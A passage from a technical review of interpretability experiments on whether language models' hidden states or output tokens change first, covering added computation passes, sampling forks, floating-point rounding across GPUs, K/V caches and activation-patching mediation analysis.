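The within-run comparison, which holds the earlier states fixed, shows a much larger contrast. Aviss compared each later pass with the first pass in the two-, three- and four-pass runs, giving six comparisons per position. The top token changed in 439 of 2,101 low-overlap comparisons (20.9%) and in 81 of 9,779 stable ones (0.8%).

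Position 0 could again account for much of this, since the 75 questions whose runs split there could supply up to 450 changes, more than the whole low-overlap total. But it can't account for all of it. In the four-pass runs, the second pass changed the top token at 88 positions, 81 of which had low overlap. At most 75 of those 81 can be position 0, so at least six were later positions. Only seven changes were at stable positions, even though stable positions outnumber later low-overlap positions several times over.

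When extra passes at a position change the hidden state a lot, they probably change the token there more often. It would be surprising if they didn't, because the token is computed from that state.

### The size of the changes, and rounding

In Aviss's data, the extra passes did more than tip the balance between tokens that were practically tied. Of the 475 token changes between runs, only 55 (11.6%) involved exact ties. In the other 420, the new token replaced one that had been more probable.

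Aviss measured the margins in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 1 nat means that the leading token is about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, and the margin is the same whether one subtracts logits or log-probabilities. In the within-run comparison, 58.3% of the changes at low-overlap positions overcame a margin of more than 1 nat. The largest margin overcome was 6.375 nats, where the leading token had been almost 600 times as probable as the runner-up. For that change, at least one logit must have moved by 3.19 or more. The new top token's median rank before the change was fourth, but in one case it was fiftieth.

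Within runs, by contrast, no token change at a stable position overcame a margin above 0.125 nats, and 54.3% of these changes were exact ties. This result doesn't apply to the comparison between runs. Even if all 55 ties between runs had occurred at stable positions, the other 169 token changes at those positions would still have overcome a nonzero margin.

Rounding could also explain the differences in hidden states. SST V2 computes in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is 1.0078. The smallest mixing weight is about three times that 0.0078 gap. If the difference between the stored vector and the current state is about as large as the state itself, mixing changes the state by more than a single rounding error would.

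Aviss tested this on about 118 million measurements at the 353 low-overlap positions, dividing the change in each dimension by the largest error that rounding that one number could cause. The median ratio was 2.9 in the first layer and 28.9 in the last. Across all layers, 91.3% of the ratios were above 1.

Rounding errors also build up over the 62 layers, so a ratio that grows with depth doesn't separate them from the effect of mixing. The first layer gives the fairest comparison, and 71.9% of the ratios there were above 1. Rounding is still an unlikely explanation for the change at position 0, where more than a third of the largest dimensions dropped off the list. Rounding is harder to dismiss for scores just below 0.976 or for token changes at small margins, and the check covered only low-overlap positions.

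Rounding clearly affects this model's text. Changing the batch size alters the order of some additions, and so how the sums are rounded. When Aviss changed it in the one-pass condition, 36 of the 198 answers switched between right and wrong. Comparing two runs with equal numbers of passes but different batch sizes, on the same overlap measure, would give a direct estimate of the noise floor.

### What the extra passes did

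The experiment supports a causal claim. Aviss set the number of passes, held the prompt and weights fixed, and compared outputs only while the preceding tokens were identical, so a different output must come from the different amount of computation. Changing the number of passes eventually changed the text for all 198 questions.

Adding passes also changed the answers, mostly for the worse. When Aviss used the same number of passes for every question, accuracy was 55.05% with one pass, 46.97% with two, 47.47% with three and 42.93% with four. Going from one pass to four lost 36 of 109 correct answers and gained 12. A version of Gemma with the same fine-tuning but no stored state scored 45.96%. Aviss's headline score of 61.11% comes from a different procedure, which starts with one pass and adds more only while the answer is wrong. This requires the answer key, so the score measures how many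 questions the model can solve with at least one of the pass counts tried, not how well it would do in use.

On 53 questions, the model wrote four different texts and reached the right answer in each. Aviss compares this with the one-in-256 chance of guessing right four times on a four-option question, and takes it as evidence of structured reasoning. The comparison rules out blind guessing. But the model will tend to answer correctly at every depth if a question is easy for it, and runs with different computations can be expected to produce different wording.

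None of this shows that the low-overlap event caused a later token change. Suppose the one-pass and four-pass runs first produce different tokens at position 7. The four-pass run made three extra passes at position 0, where the overlap fell, and three more at each of positions 1 through 7. The number of passes caused both the low overlap at position 0 and the different token at position 7. The low overlap may have led to the different token, or the later passes may have changed the token without it.

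Varying the number of passes by position would help separate these possibilities. One run could make four passes at position 0 and one at every later position, and another could make one pass at position 0 and four at every later position. If only the first run changed the token at position 7, the event at position 0 would be a much stronger candidate for the cause. Aviss notes that the architecture allows this, but each run in the ordering test used the same number of passes at every position.

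An experiment on another model, Ouro, shows that an early change in a hidden state can fade before it reaches the output. Ouro is a looped language model, which sends each token through the same block of layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used prompts whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate concept, and replaced that concept with another in Ouro's hidden states. The answer changed to match in 38% of cases when the replacement covered loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when it covered loop 2 alone, because the later loops partly rebuilt the original concept from the context. A hidden-state change after SST V2's second pass could shrink in the same way before the fourth, but finding out would require intervening on the state itself.

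### Predicting a wrong answer from position 0

Aviss also trained a probe on the hidden state at position 0 in layer 15 to predict whether a correct answer would become wrong if the model made one more pass at every later position. Aviss trained the probe repeatedly, leaving out one question each time. It flagged 29 of the 48 questions whose answers would become wrong, or 60%. Flagging the same share of questions at random would have caught 37.3%.

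This is some evidence of predictive precedence, though from a small sample. A simpler probe that used only 107 of the 5,376 dimensions caught 39 of the 48. But Aviss had selected those dimensions using a probe trained on all the questions, so the left-out question had influenced the selection.

The probe could make this prediction even if the model had computed nothing about its future text. Of the 68 examples of answers about to break, 60 came from the first pass, which at position 0 is an ordinary transformer pass whose hidden state depends only on the text so far. In those cases the probe could have detected a feature of the question, such as how hard it is for this model.

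### Controls without the mechanism

Even a striking pattern in the hidden states may be unrelated to the mechanism a researcher has in mind. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Coconut, a method that trains a model to feed its hidden states back in as inputs instead of writing out its reasoning. In tasks that require finding a path through a graph, Coconut's hidden states had seemed to show a search. Early steps spread probability over several possible nodes, and later steps concentrated it on the nodes that led to the target.

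Aswal and colleagues trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut, but gave it fixed learned tokens where Coconut feeds back its hidden states. The control showed the same search-like pattern. They also removed Coconut's hidden reasoning steps. Accuracy on the graph task barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Coconut therefore needed the hidden steps for arithmetic but not for the graph task, where the search-like pattern appeared.

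A similar control for SST V2 would mix in vectors of the same size as the stored ones but with different content, such as those stored from an unrelated question. If low overlap and token changes then appeared at the same rate, they would reflect the model's sensitivity to any disturbance of that size. If they became rarer or moved to other positions, the content of the stored state would matter.

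### An order that can come out either way

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured order in a way that didn't fix the result in advance. They studied eight looped models from four families, read off the most probable token after every loop, and recorded the loop after which that token no longer changed. Separately, they checked whether the hidden state had settled, meaning that its late steps were less than a quarter as large as its early ones.

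In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens had their final value after the first loop. Between 73% and 88% of the change in the output probabilities came afterwards, and it mainly raised the probability of the token that was already most likely. In the smallest base version of Ouro (1.4 billion parameters), the hidden state settled for only 10% to 19% of tokens over six loops. So the token usually reached its final value while the hidden state was still changing.

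In Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, by contrast, only 33% of answer tokens had their final value after the first loop, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops to reach 90%. Its hidden states settled slowly, and its top token kept changing as they settled.

Olszowiec and colleagues measure when a change ends, while Aviss measures when it begins. The difference matters for SST V2 too. Of the 81 low-overlap positions where the second pass changed the top token, only four changed again at the third pass and five at the fourth. Yet at 186 positions, the overlap between consecutive passes stayed low through the fourth. If the test had compared when the hidden state and the token stopped changing, the token would often have come first.

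## When does the token change first?

Aviss varied the computation that produces the hidden states, so the hidden states changed first. If a researcher instead varies the random numbers used in sampling, the token changes first. Rounding differences cause tiny changes in the hidden states before the first different token and large ones after it.

### Different random numbers

Akarlar investigated when a model commits to a false answer. He or she randomly sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, and labelled them by searching for expected right and wrong phrases. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw", which is right, and sometimes with "Yangon".

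Akarlar then compared the average output distributions of the correct and false runs at each step. The KL divergence between them was zero at step 0, where the model draws its first new token. At step 1, the divergence passed Akarlar's threshold of 0.5 in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. The other two, both arithmetic prompts, passed it at step 2, perhaps because the right and wrong answers began with the same token.

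The zero at step 0 is a useful check that the runs match. By step 1 the runs have different text, and a model will predict different words after "Yangon" than after "Naypyidaw" whether or not it could still correct itself. So the jump at step 1 doesn't by itself show an early commitment to a true or false path, which is how Akarlar interprets it.

The hidden state at step 0 carries some information about errors. A probe on it predicted the share of a prompt's completions that would be false, with a correlation of 0.78. Most of that correlation came from the probe distinguishing types of prompt. Among the 22 prompts about invented people, places and theories, the correlation was −0.05, and among the 14 with a false premise it was −0.20. The state at step 0 can't predict which of a prompt's 20 completions will be false, because all 20 start from the same state.

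### Patching after the tokens differ

Akarlar also patched hidden states at step 1, one layer at a time. The corruption test replaced a state in a correct run with the corresponding state from a false run, and the correction test did the reverse. Each layer had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. Corruption worked best at layer 20, where 87.5% of the patched runs became false, and correction worked best at layer 24, where 33.3% became correct. Akarlar concluded that a model enters a false path easily but has difficulty leaving it.

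The evidence for correction is modest. Of 48 new samples, 10.4% were correct without a patch, and 12.5% were correct with a patch from a correct run on a different prompt. Comparing the correcting patch with no patch gives a *p*-value of 0.025, and comparing it with the other-prompt patch gives 0.056. Neither *p*-value is adjusted for choosing the best of 28 layers.

Results for the same condition also varied a lot between sweeps. In three sweeps by Akarlar, correction at layer 20, step 1 succeeded in 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of trials. Corruption at the same layer and step succeeded in 87.5% of trials in one sweep and 58.3% in another.

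Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% of unpatched runs that are correct, but the proper baseline is the percentage that are false. In Akarlar's published counts for the 27 prompts, 55% of completions (297 of 540) were false. Corruption averaged 68.5% across layers and was 54.2% at the weakest layer. The unpatched false rate may have been higher on the eight patched prompts. If only 10.4% of unpatched samples were correct, as many as 89.6% could have been false, which is more than the corruption rate at any layer. The asymmetry between corruption and correction could therefore partly reflect how often the model gets these prompts wrong without patching.

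Even the right count of unpatched samples would be an imperfect baseline, because new samples can begin with a different token. A better control would keep the correct run's first token, resample everything after it without a patch, and count how many runs become false. A second control would patch in a state from another correct run, to measure the effect of patching itself.

The patched states also already contain information about the different token, because the model computes the state at step 1 by reading the token it drew at step 0. A state copied from the "Yangon" run into the "Naypyidaw" run therefore brings in information about "Yangon", even though the text still has "Naypyidaw". The experiment can test whether states after the first different token affect the rest of the answer, but not whether a change in hidden states produced that token. Akarlar acknowledges that the method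 measures the fork's consequences, not its mechanism. In sampled runs, the cause of the fork is already known, because only the random numbers differ.

### Why a different token changes the later states

Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem implies that changing a token almost surely changes the final hidden state. Their proof takes two different token sequences and treats the difference between the sequences' final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The components of a standard transformer make this function real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has zero probability of falling in. This function isn't zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two sequences different final states. The proof then shows that ordinary gradient training doesn't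 move randomly initialised weights into the zero-probability set.

Suppose a toy model has one weight *w*, and two sequences give the final states 2*w* and *w*². The two states are equal only when *w* is 0 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely be neither.

The theorem guarantees that a difference exists but doesn't give its size. Researchers have to measure how large it is relative to the differences that exist while the tokens still match.

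### Different rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16 (BF16), where the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 also gives 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

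Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts in a way that depends on the type of GPU and on how many requests share a batch. Two greedy runs with the same prompt and weights can therefore round differently and eventually emit different tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of GPU. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, on the same GPU.

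| Runs compared | Models and tasks | Texts that differ, 16-bit arithmetic | Texts that differ, 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hardware and batch set-ups (Yuan and colleagues) | One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, maths problems | Over 90% | 2.2% |
| Three types of GPU (Cooper and colleagues) | Three models, four benchmarks | 31–100% | 0–0.51% |
| BF16 against FP16 (Du and colleagues) | TinyLlama-1.1B, three benchmarks | 59–70% | 11–12% |

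The rate stays higher in the last row because the weights themselves differ slightly. Du and colleagues stored them in the two 16-bit formats even when they did the arithmetic in 32 bits. Across all the models they tested, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different texts in BF16 and FP16.

Differences are much rarer when counted per token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared requests processed in a batch with a reference run whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch, counting only steps where all earlier tokens matched. Across five models and three benchmarks, the token flipped on 0.3% to 1.3% of these steps. Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 0.48% of steps on maths problems. At that rate, a 200-token answer has a 62% chance of at least one flip, assuming the risk is the same and independent at every step.

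### The jump in the K/V cache

Chu and colleagues also measured how far apart the two runs' stored keys and values were. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical distance before the first different token was 0.56 for keys and 0.33 for values, with no upward trend across positions. This is the noise floor, the difference that rounding alone produces. At the first different token, the distance jumped to 41 times the noise floor for keys and 44 times for values. In the other four models, it jumped to between 12 and 82 times the noise floor.

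The jump can come before or after the token changes, depending on which step wrote the keys and values where it appears. Suppose two runs share their text through position 19 and differ at position 20. When the model reads token 19, it writes the keys and values for position 19 (column 19 of the cache) and produces token 20. It then reads token 20 and writes column 20. A jump in column 19 would be an internal change that came before the different token, since both runs had read the same text, while a jump in column 20 would be a consequence of reading different tokens.

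Chu and colleagues place the jump at "the current decode position", which could mean either column, but their repair method suggests column 20. Their software replaces a wrong token together with the column "needed to continue the next step". They warn that if the old column stayed in place, the text and the cache could correspond to different continuations. This mismatch would occur if the column held the token the model had just emitted.

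Measurements by Du and colleagues also make a jump in column 19 unlikely. They compared BF16 and FP16 hidden states at the step where the two runs first chose different tokens, and at matched steps in prompts whose runs agreed. The last-layer distance averaged 1.02 for the diverging prompts and 1.14 for the agreeing ones, so the hidden states differed no more than usual at the step that produced the different token.

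The observed order therefore depends on how large a difference the researcher counts as a change. The hidden states change first if any difference counts, but the token changes first if only a difference well above the noise floor counts.

### Drift before the first different token

Other researchers report drift while the two texts still match, which seems to conflict with a flat noise floor. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines, the programs that run a trained model, with a standard software library. The comparison used the log-probability of the top token over the text that both runs shared. For most engines the typical difference was below 0.01, but it was larger for reasoning models.

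Pape and colleagues traced how differences build up from layer to layer within one forward pass and found no single layer responsible, whereas Chu and colleagues measured the trend from one token position to the next. A difference can grow through the layers at every position and still be about the same size at position 100 as at position 10.

Du and colleagues measured the distance between TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 hidden states at the first generated token. Averaged over 50 prompts, the distance grew from 0.002 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. Yet in a matching test on 100 prompts, the two formats produced the same first token every time.

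Supposedly matched runs sometimes differ because their prompts contain different tokens, not because of rounding. In these cases, tokens differ before any hidden state does. Pape and colleagues found that one engine, Ollama, added an extra start token to the prompt even when they had asked for the raw text. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths problems by 8.34 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama-3.2, whose standard prompt template includes the date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to diverge between GPUs.

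### Do the small differences cause the flip?

In the comparison by Du and colleagues, the margin distinguished the diverging prompts (0.039) from the agreeing ones (5.73). For most of their models, the median first divergence came 34 to 50 tokens into the answer, so hidden-state differences present from the start would appear to lead the text by that much.

Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats. In BF16, switching GPU type typically shifted the margin by 0.063 nats, enough to flip some of those tokens. Near zero, the share of positions below a given margin is roughly proportional to that margin, so rounding errors a tenth as large cause about a tenth as many flips. Greater precision therefore makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

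In one case, they traced a hidden-state difference from its origin to a changed token. Their software made the results of the main matrix multiplications identical on all three types of GPU, but one token out of 381,426 generated on one benchmark still flipped. The difference first appeared in the output of the first layer's attention, where one GPU's result differed from the others' by about 0.00000006. It grew through the later layers and reached the logits at a position where the top two tokens were exactly tied on that GPU and 0.0000038 nats apart on the other two. The prompt, weights and earlier tokens were the same, so the rounding difference in the hidden state caused the flip.

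Du and colleagues reduced rounding errors in the unembedding by recomputing it in 32 bits whenever the margin fell below 0.001, without changing the hidden states at that step. The number of prompts with identical texts rose from 41 to 63 out of 100. Under BF16 and FP16, the hidden states still differed at the recomputed steps, but the difference no longer changed the token.

The researchers also intervened on the hidden states. Of the 59 diverging prompts, 34 showed the same flip when the researchers recomputed just the step where the runs diverged from scratch. Copying the FP16 run's final hidden state into the BF16 run produced the FP16 token in 71% of these 34 cases. Copying a state from an earlier layer did so in only about 36%.

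These results are compatible because, when two tokens are nearly tied, several small errors together can decide which one is chosen, and removing any one of them may be enough to reverse the choice. About half of the diverging prompts had an exact tie in BF16. For the same reason, some of the 36% may be flips that any disturbance to the run could reverse. Copying in random noise of the same size would show how many flips an irrelevant disturbance can reverse.

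### With and without the cache

Turning off the K/V cache should change only the rounding, because the software may then add numbers in a different order. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and uncached runs of LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B in FP16. In all 31,500 pairs, the two runs produced different texts. The KL divergence between their output distributions averaged 10.7 to 12.8 nats per step.

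These differences are too large and too early to come from rounding alone. Chodavarapu and Xu report that reading the prompt produces identical hidden states in both runs. Since the runs also shared their random seeds, they should give the same first token. Yet in all three models, the median first difference was at the first generated token. Mistakenly comparing one run's output with the other's at a neighbouring position could produce this pattern, and so could other faults. When Qasim and colleagues discarded the cache in six other models, they got the same 30 tokens as with it.

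The 32-bit control adds to the doubt. Chodavarapu and Xu found no flips in FP32 and concluded that FP16 rounding was the sole cause. But in the FP16 half of that control, the KL divergence was only about 0.11, roughly a hundredth of its value in the main experiment, and the flip rate was slightly over 1%. If that rate is per token, about 31% of the 32-token runs would diverge, rather than all of them. The rate is plausible for rounding and close to what Chu and colleagues found. The control therefore supports rounding as the cause of this smaller effect, but doesn't explain the larger one in the main experiment.

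The layer measurements have the same problem. Chodavarapu and Xu compared cached and uncached hidden states at step 1, the step after the first generated token. In LLaMA-2, the distance between them rose from 3.45 in layer 0 to 362 in layer 1, and in Mistral from 25.8 to 902. In Gemma, it stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 throughout.

They attribute this to rounding errors spreading through the layers. But cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was already 0.015 in Mistral's first layer, whereas Du and colleagues never saw it fall below 0.9999 between BF16 and FP16 at the first generated token. Most of the runs had already emitted different tokens at step 0, so the states at step 1 mostly come from different text, even if their position numbers were aligned.

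Chodavarapu and Xu then copied hidden states from the cached run into the uncached run at step 0. Patching one layer had almost no effect on the divergence, with a median recovery of −0.019%. Patching all layers slightly increased it on average. They inferred that the difference must be in the K/V cache.

That inference is weak. If the states at step 0 matched, as the identical prompt states suggest, the patch should have changed nothing, so its result can't be used to locate a cause. If they differed, patching every layer should have made that step's logits match, and the remaining divergence would come from later steps. Keys and values are also computed from hidden states, so failing to repair the run by patching hidden states doesn't clearly show that the fault is in the cache. Chodavarapu and Xu say the cache still needs to be patched directly.

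### The order each design builds in

For each way of producing matched runs, whether a hidden state or a token can change first depends on where the difference between the runs is introduced. In the table, "state" means a hidden state.

| Design | What differs | What stays the same | What changes first by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Random numbers | Prompt, weights, arithmetic | The token; states differ from the next position |
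| Forcing a different token | One input token | Earlier text, weights, arithmetic | The token; states differ from the position where the model reads it |
| Changing the GPU, batch size or number format | Rounding | Prompt, decoding rule, weights (apart from rounding in a new format) | The state or the logits, slightly; large state differences follow the first different token |
| Turning the cache off | Rounding after the prompt | Prompt, weights, decoding rule | The state or the logits, slightly, once the two computations differ |
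| Compressing the model | Weights | Prompt, decoding rule | The state, usually from the first position |
| Adding passes in SST V2 | Computation per token | Prompt, weights, decoding rule | The state, at the first generated position |
| Patching or steering | Chosen hidden states | Prompt, weights, random numbers | The state, at the position of the intervention |

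## How can an intervention separate the hidden state's effect from that of the tokens already written?

Once two runs have emitted different tokens, they differ in both their text and their hidden states, so comparing their later outputs can't show which difference mattered. Activation patching can help because it lets a researcher combine one run's text with a hidden state from the other.

Suppose run 0 has written "The sea was calm" and run 1 has written "The sea was rough". The researcher feeds both runs the same continuation, ", so the captain decided to", and compares two candidates for the next word, "sail" and "wait". The margin here is the logit of "sail" minus the logit of "wait", so it is negative when "wait" leads. The researcher then copies a middle layer's hidden state at the comma from one run into the other. Both runs have a comma there, but its hidden state can differ because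 attention carries information from "calm" in one run and from "rough" in the other.

### Four combinations of text and state

Two sources for the text and two for the comma's state give four combinations. The margins in this example are invented.

| | Comma's state from run 0 | Comma's state from run 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of run 0 ("calm") | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Text of run 1 ("rough") | −0.5 | −1.5 |

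Write *M*(*s*, *t*) for the margin with the state from run *s* and the text from run *t*. Four effects follow.

| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | *M*(1,1) − *M*(0,0) | −3.5 |
| State-only | *M*(1,0) − *M*(0,0) | −1.2 |
| Token-only | *M*(0,1) − *M*(0,0) | −2.5 |
| Interaction | *M*(1,1) − *M*(1,0) − *M*(0,1) + *M*(0,0) | +0.2 |

The last three add up to the total. In this example, the word "rough" puts "wait" ahead of "sail" even when the comma's state comes from the "calm" run. The state from the "rough" run alone weakens "sail" but leaves it ahead.

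The interaction shows that the state matters slightly less after "rough", where changing it lowers the margin by 1.0 instead of 1.2. The state's share of the total effect is therefore 34% or 29%, depending on which text receives the patch. An experimenter who patches in only one direction sees only one of these figures.

Tokens affect the output only through hidden states, so the name "token-only" can mislead. The token-only effect is the part of the effect that reaches the output without passing through the patched state. For example, the last position can attend directly to the word "rough". The split therefore depends on which layer and position the researcher patches. If the researcher patched the state of "calm" as it enters the first layer, the patch would swap the word itself, because that state is just the word's embedding. The "state-only" effect would then be the whole effect.

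Statisticians developed this kind of analysis, called causal mediation analysis, long before language models. It divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, among the early examples of activation patching. Meng and colleagues later used patching to look for where a model stores facts.

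### Running the four combinations

The researcher teacher-forces the same continuation in all four runs, so that a patch can't have its effect by changing the next token. In Akarlar's patched runs, the model instead generated text freely after the patch, so the final answers also reflect any tokens the patch changed. The two texts should also have the same number of tokens, so that every later position lines up.

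The researcher has to apply the patch while the model is filling the K/V cache. Suppose the patch replaces the comma's state as it enters layer 12. From layer 12 upwards, the model computes the comma's keys and values from the patched state. Positions after the comma read these keys and values, so the patch affects those positions without further intervention. The comma's keys and values in the lower layers still come from the original text, as do those for "calm" or "rough".

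Each combination needs its own fresh run. Rana (2026) reports that in the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the software mistakenly reused a cache that earlier patches had modified. Rana reran the experiments without cached keys or values.

### An experiment with a common six-token suffix

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, ran part of this design on eight models: Qwen3-4B-Base, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Zamba2-1.2B and four successive training stages of OLMo-2-7B. Khadangi used eight prompts for each of the first four models and four for each OLMo model, for a total of 48 cases.

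For each prompt, Khadangi took the two most probable usable next tokens and forced the model to emit the first in one run and the second in another, then fed it the same six tokens in both runs. In the second run, Khadangi replaced the hidden state entering a chosen layer, at a chosen position, with the corresponding state from the first run. This happened before the layer computed its attention and cache, so the replacement could affect later positions.

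The outcome was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' output distributions, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. If *J*base is the divergence without a patch and *J*patch the divergence with one, the mediation score is:

*M* = 1 − *J*patch / *J*base

Here *M* stands for mediation, not the margin. It is 0 if a patch leaves the two runs' outputs as far apart as before and 1 if the patch makes them identical. Khadangi set negative scores to 0 and, for each prompt, kept the highest score across all layers and several positions. These maxima averaged 1.000 in seven models and 0.985 in Zamba2.

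As Khadangi notes, the maximum score across layers and positions shows only that some route can carry the effect. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so the search makes at least 36 attempts per prompt. If 35 of them scored 0 and one scored 1, the reported score would still be 1. To test whether a single route works reliably, one could choose the best layer and position on one set of prompts and score them on another.

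The score also rises faster than the effect on the logits, because Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of a small difference. When the difference between the logits is small, a patch that removes half of it scores about 0.75. Khadangi also patched in only one direction, so the experiment covers three of the four combinations and can't measure the interaction.

### When full recovery is guaranteed

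Some patches must recover the whole effect in any transformer. Gao and Gao (2026) show this in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* with prompts that list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for sentences about pleasant evenings and "bar" for sentences about bad meals. The model has to label a new sentence, and swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the right answer. Gao and Gao copied the keys and values at the label tokens from the swapped prompt into the original one, in every layer. This reproduced the entire change in the margin, which was −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, −5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B.

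They point out that the result tests only the software. The patch makes the label tokens' keys and values identical to those in the swapped prompt. Every other position has the same token in both prompts and depends on the label tokens only through those keys and values. The states at those other positions, and so the logits, must therefore match the swapped prompt's, by the same layer-by-layer argument that shows fully matched runs are identical.

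Khadangi's scores of 1.000 could arise in a similar way. At the forced token's position, the state entering the first layer is that token's embedding, and copying it from the other run makes the two runs identical. If the search included that position, the maximum score had to be 1. At a position in the common suffix, a score of 1 would be real evidence but also surprising, because the other suffix positions can still attend to the forced token directly.

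Khadangi's comparison of layers and positions is more informative than the maximum. For patches at the suffix's first position, mediation was concentrated in the early layers and approached zero towards the last ones. Mediation generally fell as the patch moved further along the suffix, which fits Khadangi's explanation that later positions had already received part of the difference through the cache.

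Khadangi also patched the cache directly in Qwen, Phi and Llama, using six prompts for each model. Transplanting the whole cache would again guarantee full recovery, so Khadangi tested how little of it was enough. He divided the layers into six groups and looked for sets of groups that recovered at least 80% of the effect, but would recover less than 80% if any group were removed. On average, these sets contained 38% to 42% of the layers. Dividing the layers into only two groups raised the average to 61%, so the figure depends partly on how finely the layers are divided.

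Gao and Gao also tried more restricted patches. In SmolLM3, the label tokens' keys and values in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.94 of the −5.55 nats. In Qwen, the values alone in those layers accounted for 86% of the effect, and three of the 72 groups of attention heads that share keys and values accounted for about half of it. When Gao and Gao patched only the eight heads that most clearly read the labels, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, and patching the keys moved it by +0.56, in the wrong direction.

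Changing an example sentence instead of a label gave the opposite pattern. Replacing the compliment before "foo" with a complaint lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Copying only the label tokens' keys in layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt reproduced 2.35 nats of this drop. The label tokens are the same in both prompts, so their keys must have carried information that attention had gathered from the preceding sentence. The hidden state at a label's position therefore affected a later output even though the token there stayed the same.

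### Which layer decides the output?

Researchers also use patches to study order by layer depth. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026) swapped hidden states one layer at a time in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Swaps in the lower layers barely changed the output. The output flipped to follow the swapped state at 62% to 71% of the model's depth, depending on the model. The paper calls this a commitment transition and contrasts it with the gradual change in representations that probes find across layers. In Lys and colleagues' logit-lens result for Gemma-2-2B, the shift towards decoding to the next token came in the same range, at layer 17 of 26 (65%).

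If the swap is at the last position, the architecture determines both ends of such a curve. Swapping the final layer's state must transfer the whole output, and if both prompts end in the same token, swapping the states that enter the first layer does nothing. An experiment can only show where the change happens between these ends and how sharp it is.

The depth at which an edit has the most effect also depends on which token position the researcher edits. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as which month is two months from May. In one experiment, they steered the hidden state of the starting month towards another month, using the difference between the two months' average states. In another, they steered the last token's hidden state towards a different answer.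 Editing the starting month had the most effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while editing the last token had the most effect in the last third.

A likely explanation is that the middle layers copy information about the starting month to the last position, after which changing the source is too late. This also reconciles Khadangi's result with the late transitions, because Khadangi patched earlier positions, and a patch in the last layers has little opportunity to affect later positions.

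Rana's experiment shows that the depth depends on the task, even at the last position. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. At the position that produces the answer, Rana copied in the state from a run without the ban, one layer at a time. The test used 250 prompts, and the model had answered half of them with the forbidden word.

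Where the model had obeyed the ban, patches changed the forbidden word's probability as follows.

| Layer (of 28, counted from 0) | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 in either direction |
| 18–23 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26 | +0.24 |
| 27 | +0.38 |

The first visible effect comes at layer 18, or 64% of the depth, much like the transition in the three-model preprint. But a patch at layer 27 restores the whole output of the unbanned run, so 0.38 is the full effect of the ban. Patches at layer 25 and below recover less than a fifth of that, because later layers can still attend to the ban at earlier positions and so could suppress the forbidden word again. As Rana notes, this also explains the null result in the early layers, so that result doesn't show that the ban starts to affect the model only at layer 18.

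In the runs where the model used the forbidden word, the same patches lowered that word's probability, with the largest drop, 0.15, at layer 24. The instruction had, on average, made the word more likely in those runs, and the late states carried that effect too.

An early patch can change the output even if the layers after it don't respond to it, because layers only add to the hidden state and the patched vector can reach the last layer unchanged. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested this on prompts about facts by swapping an early component's output and then holding the late layers' contributions at their original values. Across 500 pairs of prompts, this removed 82% of the swap's effect on the output, so most of the effect depended on how the late layers responded. The late feed-forward networks alone accounted for 57 percentage points and late attention for 17, with the other 8 shared between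 them.

### States that the model would not produce

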